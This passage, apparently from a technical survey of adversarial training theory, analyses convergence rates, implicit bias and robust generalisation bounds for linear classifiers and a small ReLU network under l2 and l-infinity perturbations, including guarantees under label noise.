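For noisy data, the logistic loss with a chosen threshold looks like the best of these options, because its guarantee doesn't depend on properties of the attacked data that nobody can check. It is also strange to assume, for ordinary photographs, that half the labels in some region are effectively coin flips. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses might explain low robust accuracy in practice, but the evidence is weak. If the surrogate loss were the main problem, robust accuracy should also be low on the training images, but for the network that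 Yin and colleagues cited, it was low only on new images.

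## Gradient descent on separable data

The trouble with convex losses disappears if some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed attack. Scaling up its weights then brings the robust logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, and a small enough loss rules out mistakes on the training set, even under attack. The remaining questions are how many gradient steps this takes and which of the many robust classifiers training finds.

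For an ℓ2 attack, let γ be the largest margin that any classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 achieves on the training set, where a classifier's margin is its lowest correct-class score. The assumption is then r < γ. If r > γ, the robust loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training in this case amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

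The logistic loss at a score of zero is log 2. If the robust losses of all n training examples add up to less than log 2, each one is below log 2, because none is negative, so every example has a positive robust margin. The equivalent threshold for the average loss is (log 2)/n, which is about 0.000014 for 50,000 examples. Training may well reach full robustness on these examples long before the average loss falls that low, since a classifier with tiny weights can be robustly right on every example and still have an average loss near log 2.

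### Counting the steps to a large margin

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, counted the steps for ℓ2 attacks on inputs of length at most 1. Their simplest case is an adversarial version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates the weights only when it finds a mistake. If an example's worst-case score is zero or less, the algorithm replaces w by

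w + y x − r w/‖w‖₂.

Let w* be the unit-length classifier with margin γ. Every update raises w·w* by at least γ − r. It also raises ‖w‖₂² by at most (1 + r)², because the worst-case score wasn't positive. After T updates, w·w* is at least T(γ − r) and ‖w‖₂ is at most √T (1 + r). Since w·w* can't exceed ‖w‖₂,

T ≤ ((1 + r)/(γ − r))².

With γ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the algorithm stops after at most 144 updates, and every training example then has a margin of at least 0.2.

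For gradient descent on the logistic loss, the proof compares the trained weights with a reference classifier, w* multiplied by log k/(γ − r). The robust loss of this reference is at most 1/k. Gradient descent on a convex function closes in on any reference at a rate set by its squared distance from the start, so after k steps of size α

L_n(w_k) ≤ 1/k + [ 1/4 + log²k/(γ − r)² ] / (α(k − 1)).

The worst-case score contains r‖w‖₂, which is not differentiable at w = 0. The first step moves the weights away from zero, and Charles and colleagues show that they never come back near it. The step size must still be below 1/(2r/(γ − r) + (1 + r)²), which is 0.18 in the example.

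The number of steps is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − r), but large. With 50,000 examples, γ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the bound falls below (log 2)/n only after about 22 billion steps, compared with 144 updates for the perceptron. Most of the difference comes from requiring such a small average loss, which isn't necessary for robustness.

Ordinary gradient descent can be slower in practice and not just on paper. Charles and colleagues consider a single example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and a bad starting point such as w = (0, 10). Every ordinary step adds a multiple of x, so the second weight stays at 10 forever, and with step size 1 the first weight is at most log(k + 1) after k steps. To reach a margin of 0.9 the first weight has to be about 20.6, which takes more than 900 million steps. Adversarial training with r = 0.9 and the same step size gets there in 13, because the attack term also shrinks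 the second weight. (The bad start matters. From zero weights, ordinary training finds the best direction in one step.)

Their experiments on synthetic points and the Iris flower measurements are consistent with this. Adversarial training quickly reached a margin of about r, then increased it slowly.

It also matters that the updates are gradient steps. Suppose that each round instead refits the classifier completely, choosing any w that separates the original data and all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds. This sounds more thorough, but Charles and colleagues show that it can fail for exponentially many rounds. Their dataset has just two points, at +γ and −γ along one axis. In each round the refitted classifier leans very slightly towards that axis and otherwise points in a new direction, nearly at right angles to all the previous ones. The earlier adversarial examples lie along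 the earlier directions, so they hardly constrain the new one. A space of d dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the margin can stay below ε for

½ exp( c(d − 1)ε²/(γ + ε)² )

rounds, where c is an unspecified constant and ε ≤ r. This is a worst case over all possible refits. A refit that always picked the separator with the largest margin would succeed in the first round.

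### Where the weights end up

Since the robust loss has no minimum when r < γ, the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. As on the Gaussian data, an ℓ2 attack doesn't change the limit, which is the classifier with the largest margin, but Li and colleagues proved that it can speed up convergence. If the radius is tuned to the number of steps K, the direction error is about 1/√K for adversarial training, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/log K for ordinary training. At a million steps these are 0.001 and 0.07, before constants. The faster rate relies on choosing the radius to suit K, but an attacker's radius doesn't depend on the length of training.

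For a general ℓp attack, the limit is the unit-length w that maximises

min over i of ( y_i w·x_i − r‖w‖_q ).

The limit direction depends on two norms, because the attack enters through the dual norm while gradient descent measures length in the ℓ2 norm. For one positive example at (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack of radius r, we get the limit direction by subtracting r from each coordinate and replacing any negative value with zero. The direction is (2, 1) without an attack, (1.5, 0.5) at r = 0.5, and (1, 0) from r = 1 upwards, where training ignores the weaker coordinate.

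### Any constant step size

Until recently, the theory for ℓ∞ attacks required very small step sizes. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, note that the proof by Li and colleagues requires a step size that shrinks exponentially in √d, where d is the input dimension. For a 3,072-pixel image, the step size would be around 10⁻²⁴ if the constant in the exponent were 1.

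The theorem of Feng and Paudice allows any constant step size α > 0. Let γ_r be the largest robust margin of any unit-length classifier, u the classifier that attains it, and split the weights after k steps into a part a_k u along this direction and a sideways part s_k. Starting from zero weights, and with the losses summed over the examples,

a_k ≥ (1/γ_r) log(1 + αγ_r² k/2) and ‖s_k‖₂ ≤ C log log k,

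for large k, where C depends on the dataset and the step size. The direction error is at most 2‖s_k‖₂/a_k, so it falls as log log k/log k. The summed robust loss falls as Õ(1/k), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The first inequality has a short proof. At every step, at least one example has a worst-case score of at most γ_r a_k, so its loss has a slope of at least ½e^(−γ_r a_k). The update therefore raises a_k by at least ½αγ_r e^(−γ_r a_k), so e^(γ_r a_k) grows by at least αγ_r²/2 per step. Taking logarithms gives the result. Bounding the sideways part is harder and requires a comparison with reference classifiers that also drift sideways, about as fast as log log k.

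Feng and Paudice prove that the rate for the direction can't be improved in general, using two positive examples, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and an ℓ∞ radius of ¼. After the first step both weights are positive, so the attacker lowers every coordinate by ¼, leaving (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The best direction is (1, 0), but the second example keeps adding to the second weight. These additions shrink like e^(−w₂/4)/k, so e^(w₂/4) grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about log k. The second weight is therefore about 4 log log k, while the first is about 4 log k.

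The ratio log log k/log k is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so training a million times longer removes only slightly more than a third of the error. This slow convergence hardly affects robustness here. When the second weight is 0.19 times the first, no ℓ∞ attack smaller than 0.46 succeeds on either example, and training forever would raise that threshold only to 0.5.

### A bad dataset for every training budget

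The Õ(1/k) rate holds for a fixed dataset, and its hidden constant may be very large. Feng and Paudice prove that no constant step size avoids this. For any ℓ∞ radius r between 0 and 2 and any budget of K > 64/r steps, they construct a dataset on which the robust loss at step K is at least log(1 + r/192) for every constant step size.

The dataset is a single example with label +1,

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4K² and q² small coordinates.

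Nothing about the problem is obviously hard. The input has length √5 and the classifier (1, 0, …, 0) has a robust margin of 2 − r, neither of which depends on K. The learner only has to ignore the small coordinates.

Gradient descent fails to do so. When all weights are zero, the attacker gains nothing by moving the input, so the first step gives every small coordinate a positive weight of α/(2q). The attacker then lowers each small coordinate from 1/q to 1/q − r, which is negative, and the next step pushes the weights on these coordinates below zero. The attacker responds by raising the same coordinates, which pushes the weights back above zero, and they continue to overshoot zero in this way.

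Each of these weights does little harm alone, but there are 16K⁴ of them, and the attacker can lower the score by r times the sum of their sizes. If the step size is large, the small coordinates together lower the worst-case score by at least αrK²/2, while the first coordinate raises it by at most 4αK. Since K > 64/r, the decrease is at least eight times the increase. If the step size is small, an increase of at most 4αK is too small to reduce the loss much.

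At r = 1 the guaranteed lower bound on the loss is only 0.005, because it has to hold for even the shortest budgets. For K = 10,000 the same argument shows that the loss stays above 0.66, close to the 0.693 of a classifier that outputs zero for every input.

This lower bound doesn't contradict the Õ(1/k) rate, which applies to a fixed dataset once training has run long enough. For the lower bound, the dataset is chosen after the number of steps K is fixed, and has dimension 16K⁴ + 1 so that K steps are not enough. The loss on each of these datasets still goes to zero eventually, but Feng and Paudice show that it rises at infinitely many steps, so it never settles into a steady decline.

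Wu and co-authors proved in 2024 that the loss in ordinary training on separable data eventually falls at every step, and that a step size proportional to K reduces it to Õ(1/K²) after K steps. No such speed-up can hold uniformly for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

However, the construction is very different from real data. The condition K > 64/r with r < 2 requires at least 33 steps, and therefore an input with about 19 million coordinates, so the theorem does not apply to images with 3,072 coordinates.

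It's also specific to ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 bound of Charles and colleagues doesn't depend on the dimension, so it is the same for every dataset with the same n and γ. An ℓ2 attack creates a kink in the loss only where all the weights are zero, whereas an ℓ∞ attack creates one wherever any weight is zero. The weights in this construction keep jumping across 16K⁴ of these kinks.

### From training margins to new inputs

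For linear classifiers, the ramp-loss inequality converts a robust margin on the training set into a bound on the error on new inputs. If every training example has a robust margin of at least ρ under unit-length weights, the training term is zero and only the complexity term 2R_adv/ρ and the confidence term remain.

A simple way to guarantee such a margin is to train against a stronger attacker than the one we expect. Return to the perceptron example, with inputs of length at most 1, γ = 0.3 and training radius 0.2. If the real attacker has an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, every training example keeps a robust margin of at least ρ = 0.1. With n = 50,000, R_adv is at most 1.05/√50,000 ≈ 0.0047, so with 99% confidence

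robust error ≤ 0.094 + 0.022, or about 11.6%,

after at most 144 updates. This accounts for all four gaps at once and the answer is useful, which is rare in this subject. The price is the assumption that a linear classifier separates all 50,000 examples by 0.3. A few wrong labels are usually enough to break it, and noisy data need a different kind of guarantee.

### How the optimiser can make the bound worse

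Gradient descent also favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm, which may be the wrong norm for ℓ∞ attacks. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compare it with coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step and favours a small ℓ1 norm. They prove that, with the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent approaches the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and coordinate descent approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

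Suppose some classifier w* has a worst-case score of at least 1 on every possible example. Among classifiers whose norm is no larger than that of w*, the one with the largest robust margin then also scores at least 1 on every training example, so we can take ρ = 1. The complexity terms are

- ℓ1 norm: (2 max‖x‖_∞ √(2 log 2d) + r) ‖w*‖₁/√n
- ℓ2 norm: (2 max‖x‖₂ + r√d) ‖w*‖₂/√n.

(The proposition that Tsilivis and colleagues print has smaller constants and omits the condition that w* scores at least 1. Without some such condition one could shrink w*, and the complexity term with it, to nothing.)

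Which term is smaller depends on how many coordinates carry the signal and how many are active in each input. Here are the terms, multiplied by √n, for d = 10,000 when every nonzero entry of w* and of the inputs is ±1. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because w* still needs rescaling to score 1.

| Nonzero entries of w* | Nonzero entries of each input | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
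|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 89 + 10r | 20 + 316r |
| 10 | 10,000 | 89 + 10r | 632 + 316r |
| 10,000 | 10 | 89,000 + 10,000r | 632 + 10,000r |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 89,000 + 10,000r | 20,000 + 10,000r |

In the first row, gradient descent has the better bound without an attacker but the worse one once r exceeds about 0.23. Tsilivis and colleagues call this "the price of implicit bias", meaning that a preference that was harmless in ordinary training becomes harmful under attack. In the third row, where the signal is spread thinly, gradient descent has the better bound at every radius.

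The same effect appears in the example at (2, 1). With r = 0.5, gradient descent approaches (1.5, 0.5), which withstands ℓ∞ attacks of up to 1.75, while coordinate descent approaches (1, 0), which withstands attacks of up to 2. Coordinate descent also easily handles the bad dataset of Feng and Paudice, for instance at r = 1, because it puts all its weight on the first coordinate.

The simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues agree with the comparison of bounds. On Gaussian data, the methods generalised about equally well without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent had a larger gap between robust training and test accuracy than coordinate descent. Gradient descent did better when Tsilivis and colleagues rewrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v². This leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged but alters the path training takes. They also found evidence in deep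 networks that the choice of algorithm matters more under stronger attacks.

### Slow margins in a small network

Few exact convergence rates are known for nonlinear networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, obtained one for non-adversarial training. Their network has two ReLU neurons and a one-dimensional input, and the training set is a negative example at −1 and a positive one at +1. The best decision threshold is 0, which puts both examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If gradient descent starts with a loss below 0.5 and takes small enough steps, the smaller of the two distances approaches 1, but for almost every starting point the shortfall after k steps shrinks only like 1/log k.

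The threshold is the difference between the two neurons' biases, which settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, divided by a quantity that grows like log k. Halving the shortfall therefore requires squaring the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, which seems too strong for this example. If the constant is 0.5, the distance is already about 0.96 after a million steps, and only the last few per cent are impractical to gain. Their theorem doesn't establish whether adversarial training would close that gap any faster.

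## Linear classifiers with noisy labels: the guarantee for convex losses

Zou and colleagues extend the guarantees for separable data to data with agnostic label noise. They prove that adversarial training with the logistic or hinge loss finds a linear classifier whose robust error is at most a multiple of OPT, or of √OPT if the data has no margin. Such a bound can't be tightened to OPT itself, because convex losses aren't consistent under attack.

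The attack gap is zero for linear classifiers, so the proof bounds the optimisation, sampling and surrogate gaps in turn. The inputs satisfy ‖x‖_p ≤ 1, the radius r is at most 1, and the loss is convex and decreasing, with a slope of magnitude at most 1. Let w* be the linear classifier with ‖w*‖_q = 1 whose robust error is OPT. The reference classifier v = W w* makes the same predictions as w* but multiplies every score by W, which is chosen at the end of the proof.

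### Reaching the loss of the reference classifier

The algorithm is the usual training loop with step size α, started from zero weights and using the exact worst perturbation. For current weights w, this perturbation moves coordinate j of an input by

δ_j = −r y sign(w_j) |w_j|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

The analysis follows the squared distance between the weights and v, which obeys

‖w_k − v‖₂² − ‖w_(k+1) − v‖₂² ≥ 2α [L_n(w_k) − L_n(v)] − α²H.

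H is the largest possible squared length of a perturbed input, at most 4 for ℓ2 attacks and 4d for ℓ∞ attacks. The first term on the right comes from convexity and from how the inputs are perturbed. The perturbations at step k target w_k, so on the perturbed inputs the loss of w_k equals its robust loss, and the loss of v is at most the robust loss of v.

Set α = ε/H. While the robust training loss exceeds L_n(v) by more than ε, every step reduces the squared distance by at least αε. The squared distance starts at ‖v‖₂² and can't go below zero, so some iterate among the first

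K = ‖v‖₂²/(αε) = H‖v‖₂²/ε²

has a robust training loss of at most L_n(v) + ε. (Zou and colleagues use a step size four times smaller, which the argument doesn't need.) The first iterate to get there is no further from v than the starting point was, so its length is at most 2‖v‖₂. Nothing here involves the labels, so the result holds however noisy they are.

The guarantee applies to that iterate, not the last one. A suitable iterate is easy to find, because the inner maximisation is exact and so the robust training loss can be computed at every step. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, ‖v‖₂ is at most W, so one can keep the iterate with the lowest robust training loss among those with norm at most 2W.

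### From the sample to the population

The limit on the length of the weights is what makes the next step possible. For an ℓ2 attack and weights of length at most 2W, the complexity bound for linear classifiers gives R_adv ≤ 2W(1 + r/2)/√n. The selected classifier ŵ then satisfies

L(ŵ) ≤ L(v) + ε + S,

where S consists of 2R_adv and confidence terms that also scale like W/√n. For an ℓ∞ attack, S is about √d times larger, since an input with coordinates up to 1 can have an ℓ2 length of √d.

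Zou and colleagues state a weaker version. They multiply the complexity by the largest possible loss, which is proportional to W, so their sampling term grows like W². The contraction lemma makes this extra factor unnecessary.

### The soft margin function

All that remains is to bound L(v), the robust loss of the reference classifier on the population. This depends on how many inputs lie close to its boundary. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, introduced the soft margin function for this purpose, in an analysis without an attacker:

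φ(γ) = P[ |w*·x| ≤ γ ].

Since ‖w*‖_q = 1, φ(γ) is the probability that an input lies within ℓp distance γ of the boundary. If the data have a hard margin γ₀, φ is zero below γ₀. If the score w*·x has a probability density of at most U, φ(γ) ≤ 2Uγ. For any log-concave distribution with unit variance in every direction, such as a standard Gaussian, U = 1 is enough when ‖w*‖₂ = 1.

Now sort the examples by the worst-case score y w*·x − r:

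- If it is zero or less, the attacker defeats w*. These examples have probability OPT. Their worst-case score under v is at least −(1 + r)W, so each has a loss of at most ℓ(0) + (1 + r)W.
- If it is between 0 and γ, the input lies within r + γ of the boundary. These examples have probability at most φ(r + γ) and a loss of at most ℓ(0).
- If it is above γ, the loss is at most ℓ(Wγ).

Adding the three contributions gives, for every γ > 0,

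L(v) ≤ [ℓ(0) + (1 + r)W] OPT + ℓ(0) φ(r + γ) + ℓ(Wγ).

This report uses (1 + r)W where the printed lemma has W, because the attacker can increase the length of the inputs to 1 + r. W would be right if the perturbed inputs also had length at most 1.

### The theorem and the choice of γ

Choose W so that the last contribution equals ε, which means W = ℓ⁻¹(ε)/γ. For the logistic loss, ℓ⁻¹(ε) is close to log(1/ε). Dividing by ℓ(0) then gives, with high probability,

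robust error of ŵ ≤ OPT + (1 + r) ℓ⁻¹(ε) OPT / (ℓ(0)γ) + φ(r + γ) + (2ε + S)/ℓ(0).

One ε is the optimisation gap and the other is the loss that v still has on its confidently correct examples. (The published formula counts only one of them.)

As γ grows, the second and third terms change in opposite directions. With a small γ, few inputs count as close to the boundary, but v must have large weights to give all the others confident scores. Each wrong label then adds a large loss, because a convex loss keeps growing as the score gets more wrong. With a large γ, wrong labels add less loss, but φ(r + γ) may cover much of the data. The learner doesn't have to choose γ explicitly, because γ enters the algorithm only through the length of training.

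Zou and colleagues print ℓ⁻¹(1/ε) where they must mean ℓ⁻¹(ε). For the logistic loss and ε = 0.005, the printed expression is ℓ⁻¹(200), about −200, which would make the weights point the wrong way. They use the correct value, roughly log(1/ε), in their proofs.

### Data with a hard margin

Suppose |w*·x| ≥ γ₀ for every input, whether or not its label is right, and let the attacker's radius be r = (1 − ν)γ₀ for some ν between 0 and 1. The attacker can then defeat w* only on examples whose label is already wrong, so OPT is simply the share of wrong labels. Taking γ = νγ₀ makes the φ term zero, and with ε = OPT the bound becomes

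robust error = Õ( OPT / (νγ₀) ).

Take γ₀ = 0.2, ν = 0.5 and OPT = 0.5%, with an ℓ2 attack. Then r = 0.1, γ = 0.1, ℓ⁻¹(0.005) = 5.30 and W = 53. As printed, the bound is

0.5% + (53/0.693) × 0.5% + 0.7% ≈ 39%

before the optimisation and sampling terms. Restoring the factor 1 + r raises it to 43%. The choice ε = OPT is convenient but not the best one here. Letting ℓ(Wγ) be 0.057 reduces W to 28.4 and the bound to 31%, which is still about 60 times OPT.

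The other terms are worse. With W = 28.4, n = 50,000 and 99% confidence, the sampling terms add 3.2 to the bound, or 320 percentage points. Most of that comes from the size of the largest possible loss, which a small change to the proof removes from the bound. Because a robust error counts as at most 1, one can cap each loss at ℓ(0) before applying the complexity bound to ŵ. The sampling terms then add 74 percentage points at n = 50,000 and 16 at n = 1,000,000. Reaching an optimisation gap of 0.005 takes up to 130 million steps, and reaching a gap of 0.05 takes up to 1.3 million.

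A one-dimensional example suggests that the factor 1/(νγ₀) reflects a real limitation and isn't just a product of the proof. Suppose a share η of the inputs is at 1 with the wrong label, −1, and the rest are at 0.2 with label +1. With r = 0.1, a small positive weight w gives worst-case scores of 0.1w on the correct examples and −1.1w on the wrong ones. Increasing w from zero therefore raises the average loss once 1.1η ≥ 0.1(1 − η), which happens at η = 1/12. From that noise level on, the robust logistic loss is lowest at w = 0, so training does not produce a useful classifier, even though any positive weight has a robust error of only 8.3% at η = 1/12. OPT/(νγ₀) is 0.83 there, so apart from the logarithm, the theorem's bound stops being informative at about the noise level where training fails.

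The cause is the same in higher dimensions. In the gradient, one wrong example far from the boundary can outweigh many correct examples close to it. Long and Servedio proved in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that no algorithm that learns by minimising a convex loss can guarantee an error of ε at margin γ once the noise rate exceeds a constant times εγ. Their noise is stronger than label noise because an adversary can also corrupt inputs, but their setting has no perturbations at test time.

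### Data without a margin

Most data have some inputs near any boundary. For these, Zou and colleagues assume anti-concentration, which means that the density of the inputs is bounded when projected onto any two-dimensional plane. What matters for the bound is the density of the score. If it is at most U for every classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1, and the attack is ℓ2, the terms that depend on γ are about

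c OPT/γ + 2Uγ, with c = (1 + r) ℓ⁻¹(ε)/ℓ(0).

The two terms are equal at γ = √(c OPT/(2U)), where they sum to 2√(2Uc OPT), which is the Õ(√OPT) guarantee. With U = 1 and a negligible radius, the bound is about 55% when OPT is 0.5%, which is worse than guessing, and about 10% when OPT is 0.01%.

For an ℓ∞ attack, w* has ‖w*‖₁ = 1, and its ℓ2 norm can be anywhere from 1/√d to 1. A classifier with small ℓ2 weights has scores bunched close to zero, so 2Uγ becomes 2Uγ/‖w*‖₂ and the bound becomes

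2√( 2Uc OPT / ‖w*‖₂ ).

This expression does not depend on the dimension d if w* has a single nonzero coordinate, but the bound grows by a factor of d^(1/4) if w* uses all coordinates equally. That factor is 7.4 for a 3,072-pixel image. For a general ℓp attack with p ≥ 2, the worst-case factor is d^(1/4 − 1/(2p)).

For ℓ∞ attacks, the preprint has an extra term of √d × OPT that is missing from the abstract of the conference version by Zou and colleagues. The term can safely be left out. It arises because φ(r + γ) also counts the inputs within r of the boundary, but the attacker already defeats w* on those, so the OPT term includes them. Only the band between r and r + γ needs counting, and its probability doesn't depend on r. Also, √d × OPT is the square of d^(1/4)√OPT, so, ignoring constants, it is the smaller of the two whenever the bound is below 1.

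### The radius can't be much larger than OPT

The corollary also needs a lower limit on the density near the origin, which Zou and colleagues call anti-anti-concentration. This has an awkward consequence. An attacker can flip the prediction on every input within r of the boundary, whatever its label. If the density of the score is at least 1/U′ there, then for an ℓ2 attack

OPT ≥ φ(r) ≥ 2r/U′,

so r is at most a constant times OPT. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, a radius of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, already forces OPT up to 8%. A guarantee proportional to √OPT is useless there. The theorem is informative only when the attack is tiny compared with the spread of the data.

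The restriction comes from the data, not the proof. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan interpret the same fact more favorably. For the log-concave data they study, the probability that an input lies within r of a linear classifier's boundary is proportional to r, so they count linear classifiers as robust.

For ℓ∞ attacks on a classifier that spreads its weight evenly, the restriction is much tighter, because OPT is at least a constant times r√d. Substituting this into d^(1/4)√OPT gives at least √(rd), ignoring constants. The guarantee can therefore be below 1 only if r is less than about 1/d. For 3,072 pixels, this limit is 0.0003, or a twelfth of one grey level.

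If all the labels are right, the same argument gives a better result than the corollary does. The attacker then defeats w* only on inputs within r of the boundary, and their worst-case score under v is at least −rW, not −(1 + r)W. Choosing γ = r gives

robust error ≤ φ(2r) + (ℓ⁻¹(ε)/ℓ(0)) φ(r) + ε/ℓ(0)

before the other gaps, which is Õ(OPT). For Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 radius of 0.0063, OPT is 0.5% and this bound is about 5.5%. So the square root is the price of wrong labels far from the boundary, not of the attack.

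### The cost of rescaling

The ℓ2 corollary combines two assumptions that fit together only in low dimensions. It requires ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 and also treats U as a constant that doesn't depend on d. But a score with density at most U has a variance of at least 1/(12U²), the variance of a uniform distribution of that height. The variances along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1 when ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1, so

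d ≤ 12U².

With U = 1, the assumptions allow at most 12 dimensions. (For ℓ∞ attacks there is no such conflict. Inputs spread uniformly over the cube from −1 to 1 satisfy ‖x‖_∞ ≤ 1 and have variance 1/3 in every direction.)

One fix is to take inputs with unit variance in every direction and divide them by their largest length, which is at least √d. The density U then grows by at least √d, the radius shrinks by the same factor, and the ℓ2 guarantee becomes d^(1/4)√OPT at best, which has the same dimension factor as the worst case for ℓ∞. The same answer follows without rescaling if one keeps the largest input length B explicit, as Frei and colleagues do. In their bound, a wrong label contributes up to WB instead of W.

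Their analysis of unbounded data gives a better bound. The loss from a wrong label depends on the score |w*·x|, which is usually far smaller than the length of x. Suppose the chance that |w*·x| exceeds t is at most a₁e^(−t/a₂) (sub-exponential tails). Even if the wrong labels fall on the examples with the largest scores, the average score of those examples is at most a₂(1 + log(a₁/OPT)). For Gaussian inputs and 0.5% wrong labels, this average is at most 3.1, compared with a typical input length of 55 in 3,072 dimensions. Using the score instead of the length removes the power of d from the surrogate gap and leaves Õ(√OPT), the bound Frei and colleagues prove without an attacker. An ℓ2 attack adds only r to each score. The dimension still affects the sampling term, which depends on the length of the inputs.

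The bound for Gaussian data is still loose. With 0.5% wrong labels and a negligible radius, the three-way split above gives 62%. For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = z + ℓ(z), so one can also calculate the loss of v directly. It is at most about

0.656/W + 0.0155W,

where the first part comes from inputs near the boundary and the second from the wrong labels. The minimum is 0.20, at W = 6.5, which gives a robust error of at most 29%. The direct calculation also avoids the factor log(1/ε).

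### How many examples and steps

The powers of d and OPT in the two corollaries don't all follow from the theorem, so it's worth deriving them again. The main term in both cases is about W × OPT. For ℓ2 attacks the sampling term is about W/√n, and the two match when n is about 1/OPT². The margin cancels. For ℓ∞ attacks, n is d times larger. The number of steps is HW²/ε², with ε = OPT. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

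| Setting | Robust error | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard margin, ℓ2 | OPT/(νγ₀) | 1/OPT² | 1/(νγ₀ OPT)² |
| Hard margin, ℓ∞ | OPT/(νγ₀) | d/OPT² | d/(νγ₀ OPT)² |
| Bounded density, ℓ2, ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 and U constant | √OPT | 1/OPT² | 1/OPT³ |
| Bounded density, ℓ∞ | d^(1/4)√OPT | d/OPT² | d^(3/2)/OPT³ |

For unit-variance data with light tails and an ℓ2 attack, the number of examples needed becomes d/OPT², so the dimension d affects the sample size instead of the error bound.

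Zou and colleagues require more examples in the hard-margin case, 1/(γ₀⁴ν²OPT²). Part of the difference arises because they make the sampling term as small as OPT rather than just as small as the main term, and part comes from the unnecessary factor of W. But their own theorem would then give ν⁴ instead of ν², and another factor of d² for ℓ∞ attacks, which they lose when simplifying the largest possible loss. Their step counts also contain negative powers of d for p > 2, which would imply that, with a fixed step size, training gets faster as the dimension grows. This mistake comes from a comparison of norms. For p ≥ 2, ‖w*‖₂ is at most ‖w*‖_q, so converting between them adds no power of d, and the dimension enters through H and γ. None of these mistakes affects the error rates in the corollaries.

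The appendix has a version for stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step. Its error bound is a constant times L(v). For the logistic loss that constant is 32, compared with 1/ℓ(0) = 1.44 in the main theorem, so the bound is vacuous unless the reference classifier's robust loss is below about 0.03. The fresh examples don't improve the rate either. Zou and colleagues suggest that the remaining terms shrink like 1/K, but their proof requires at least 8H‖v‖₂²/ε² steps, so ε can't shrink faster than 1/√K.

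### Whether the square root is necessary

The square root is sometimes unavoidable even without an attacker. For any OPT up to 1%, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) constructed a two-dimensional distribution on which the exact minimiser of the logistic loss has an error of at least √OPT/(60π) (*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*). Adversarial training includes this case (r = 0), so no analysis of it with the logistic loss can improve on the square root for all data of this kind.

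In the construction, the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, and most inputs are spread evenly over a disc. Two small squares of wrongly labelled inputs, with total probability OPT, lie at 45 degrees to the correct boundary. Two strips of correctly labelled inputs, each √OPT wide, lie along the boundary, one on the upper right and one on the lower left. The squares and the strips tilt the minimiser in the same direction. If the tilt were less than √OPT/30, the gradient of the loss couldn't be zero, so the minimiser must tilt by at least that much and misclassify a slice of the disc proportional to the tilt.

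The constant in the lower bound is small, though. At OPT = 1% the bound is 0.05%, which is uninformative because it is less than OPT. The bound exceeds OPT only when fewer than about 3 labels in 100,000 are wrong. So the example establishes the rate, but it doesn't show that the logistic loss does badly at realistic noise levels.

The example also depends on the strips ending abruptly. Ji and colleagues prove that the error improves to Õ(OPT) if the density, projected onto any plane, changes at a limited rate around any circle centered at the origin. The density of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction is constant around such a circle, so for Gaussian data with a few wrong labels, the 29% calculated above probably comes more from converting loss to error than from the classifier that training finds. Their proof doesn't include an attacker, but Zou and colleagues get O(OPT) under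 ℓ2 perturbations by replacing the logistic loss with a nonconvex, sigmoid-shaped one.

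## Linear classifiers with noisy labels: better losses and computational limits

The square root in the convex-loss guarantee comes from wrong labels far from the boundary. Zou and colleagues remove it for ℓ2 attacks by training on a loss that levels off as a score gets more wrong. They assume that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that their density on any plane is bounded above, and bounded below near the origin.

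### A loss that levels off

The loss depends on the normalised score z = y w·x′/‖w‖_q, so lengthening the weights doesn't change it:

ℓ(z) = e^(−z/σ) for z > 0, and 2 − e^(z/σ) for z ≤ 0.

The loss falls from 2 to 0 in an S shape and equals 1 at the boundary. The magnitude of its slope is e^(−|z|/σ)/σ, so only examples with worst-case scores within a few σ of zero have much influence. Zou and colleagues set σ = r.

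In the one-dimensional data on which the logistic loss failed, a share η of the inputs are at 1 with wrong labels, the rest are at 0.2 with correct labels, and r = 0.1. Near w = 0, a wrong example contributes 11 times as much to the gradient of the logistic loss as a correct one. With the S-shaped loss at w = 1, the slope at a correct example is about 22,000 times the slope at a wrong one. Normalisation leaves only two classifiers here, w = 1 and w = −1. The S-shaped loss is lower at w = 1, the better classifier, until 44% of the labels are wrong, whereas the logistic loss is lower there only until 17% are wrong.

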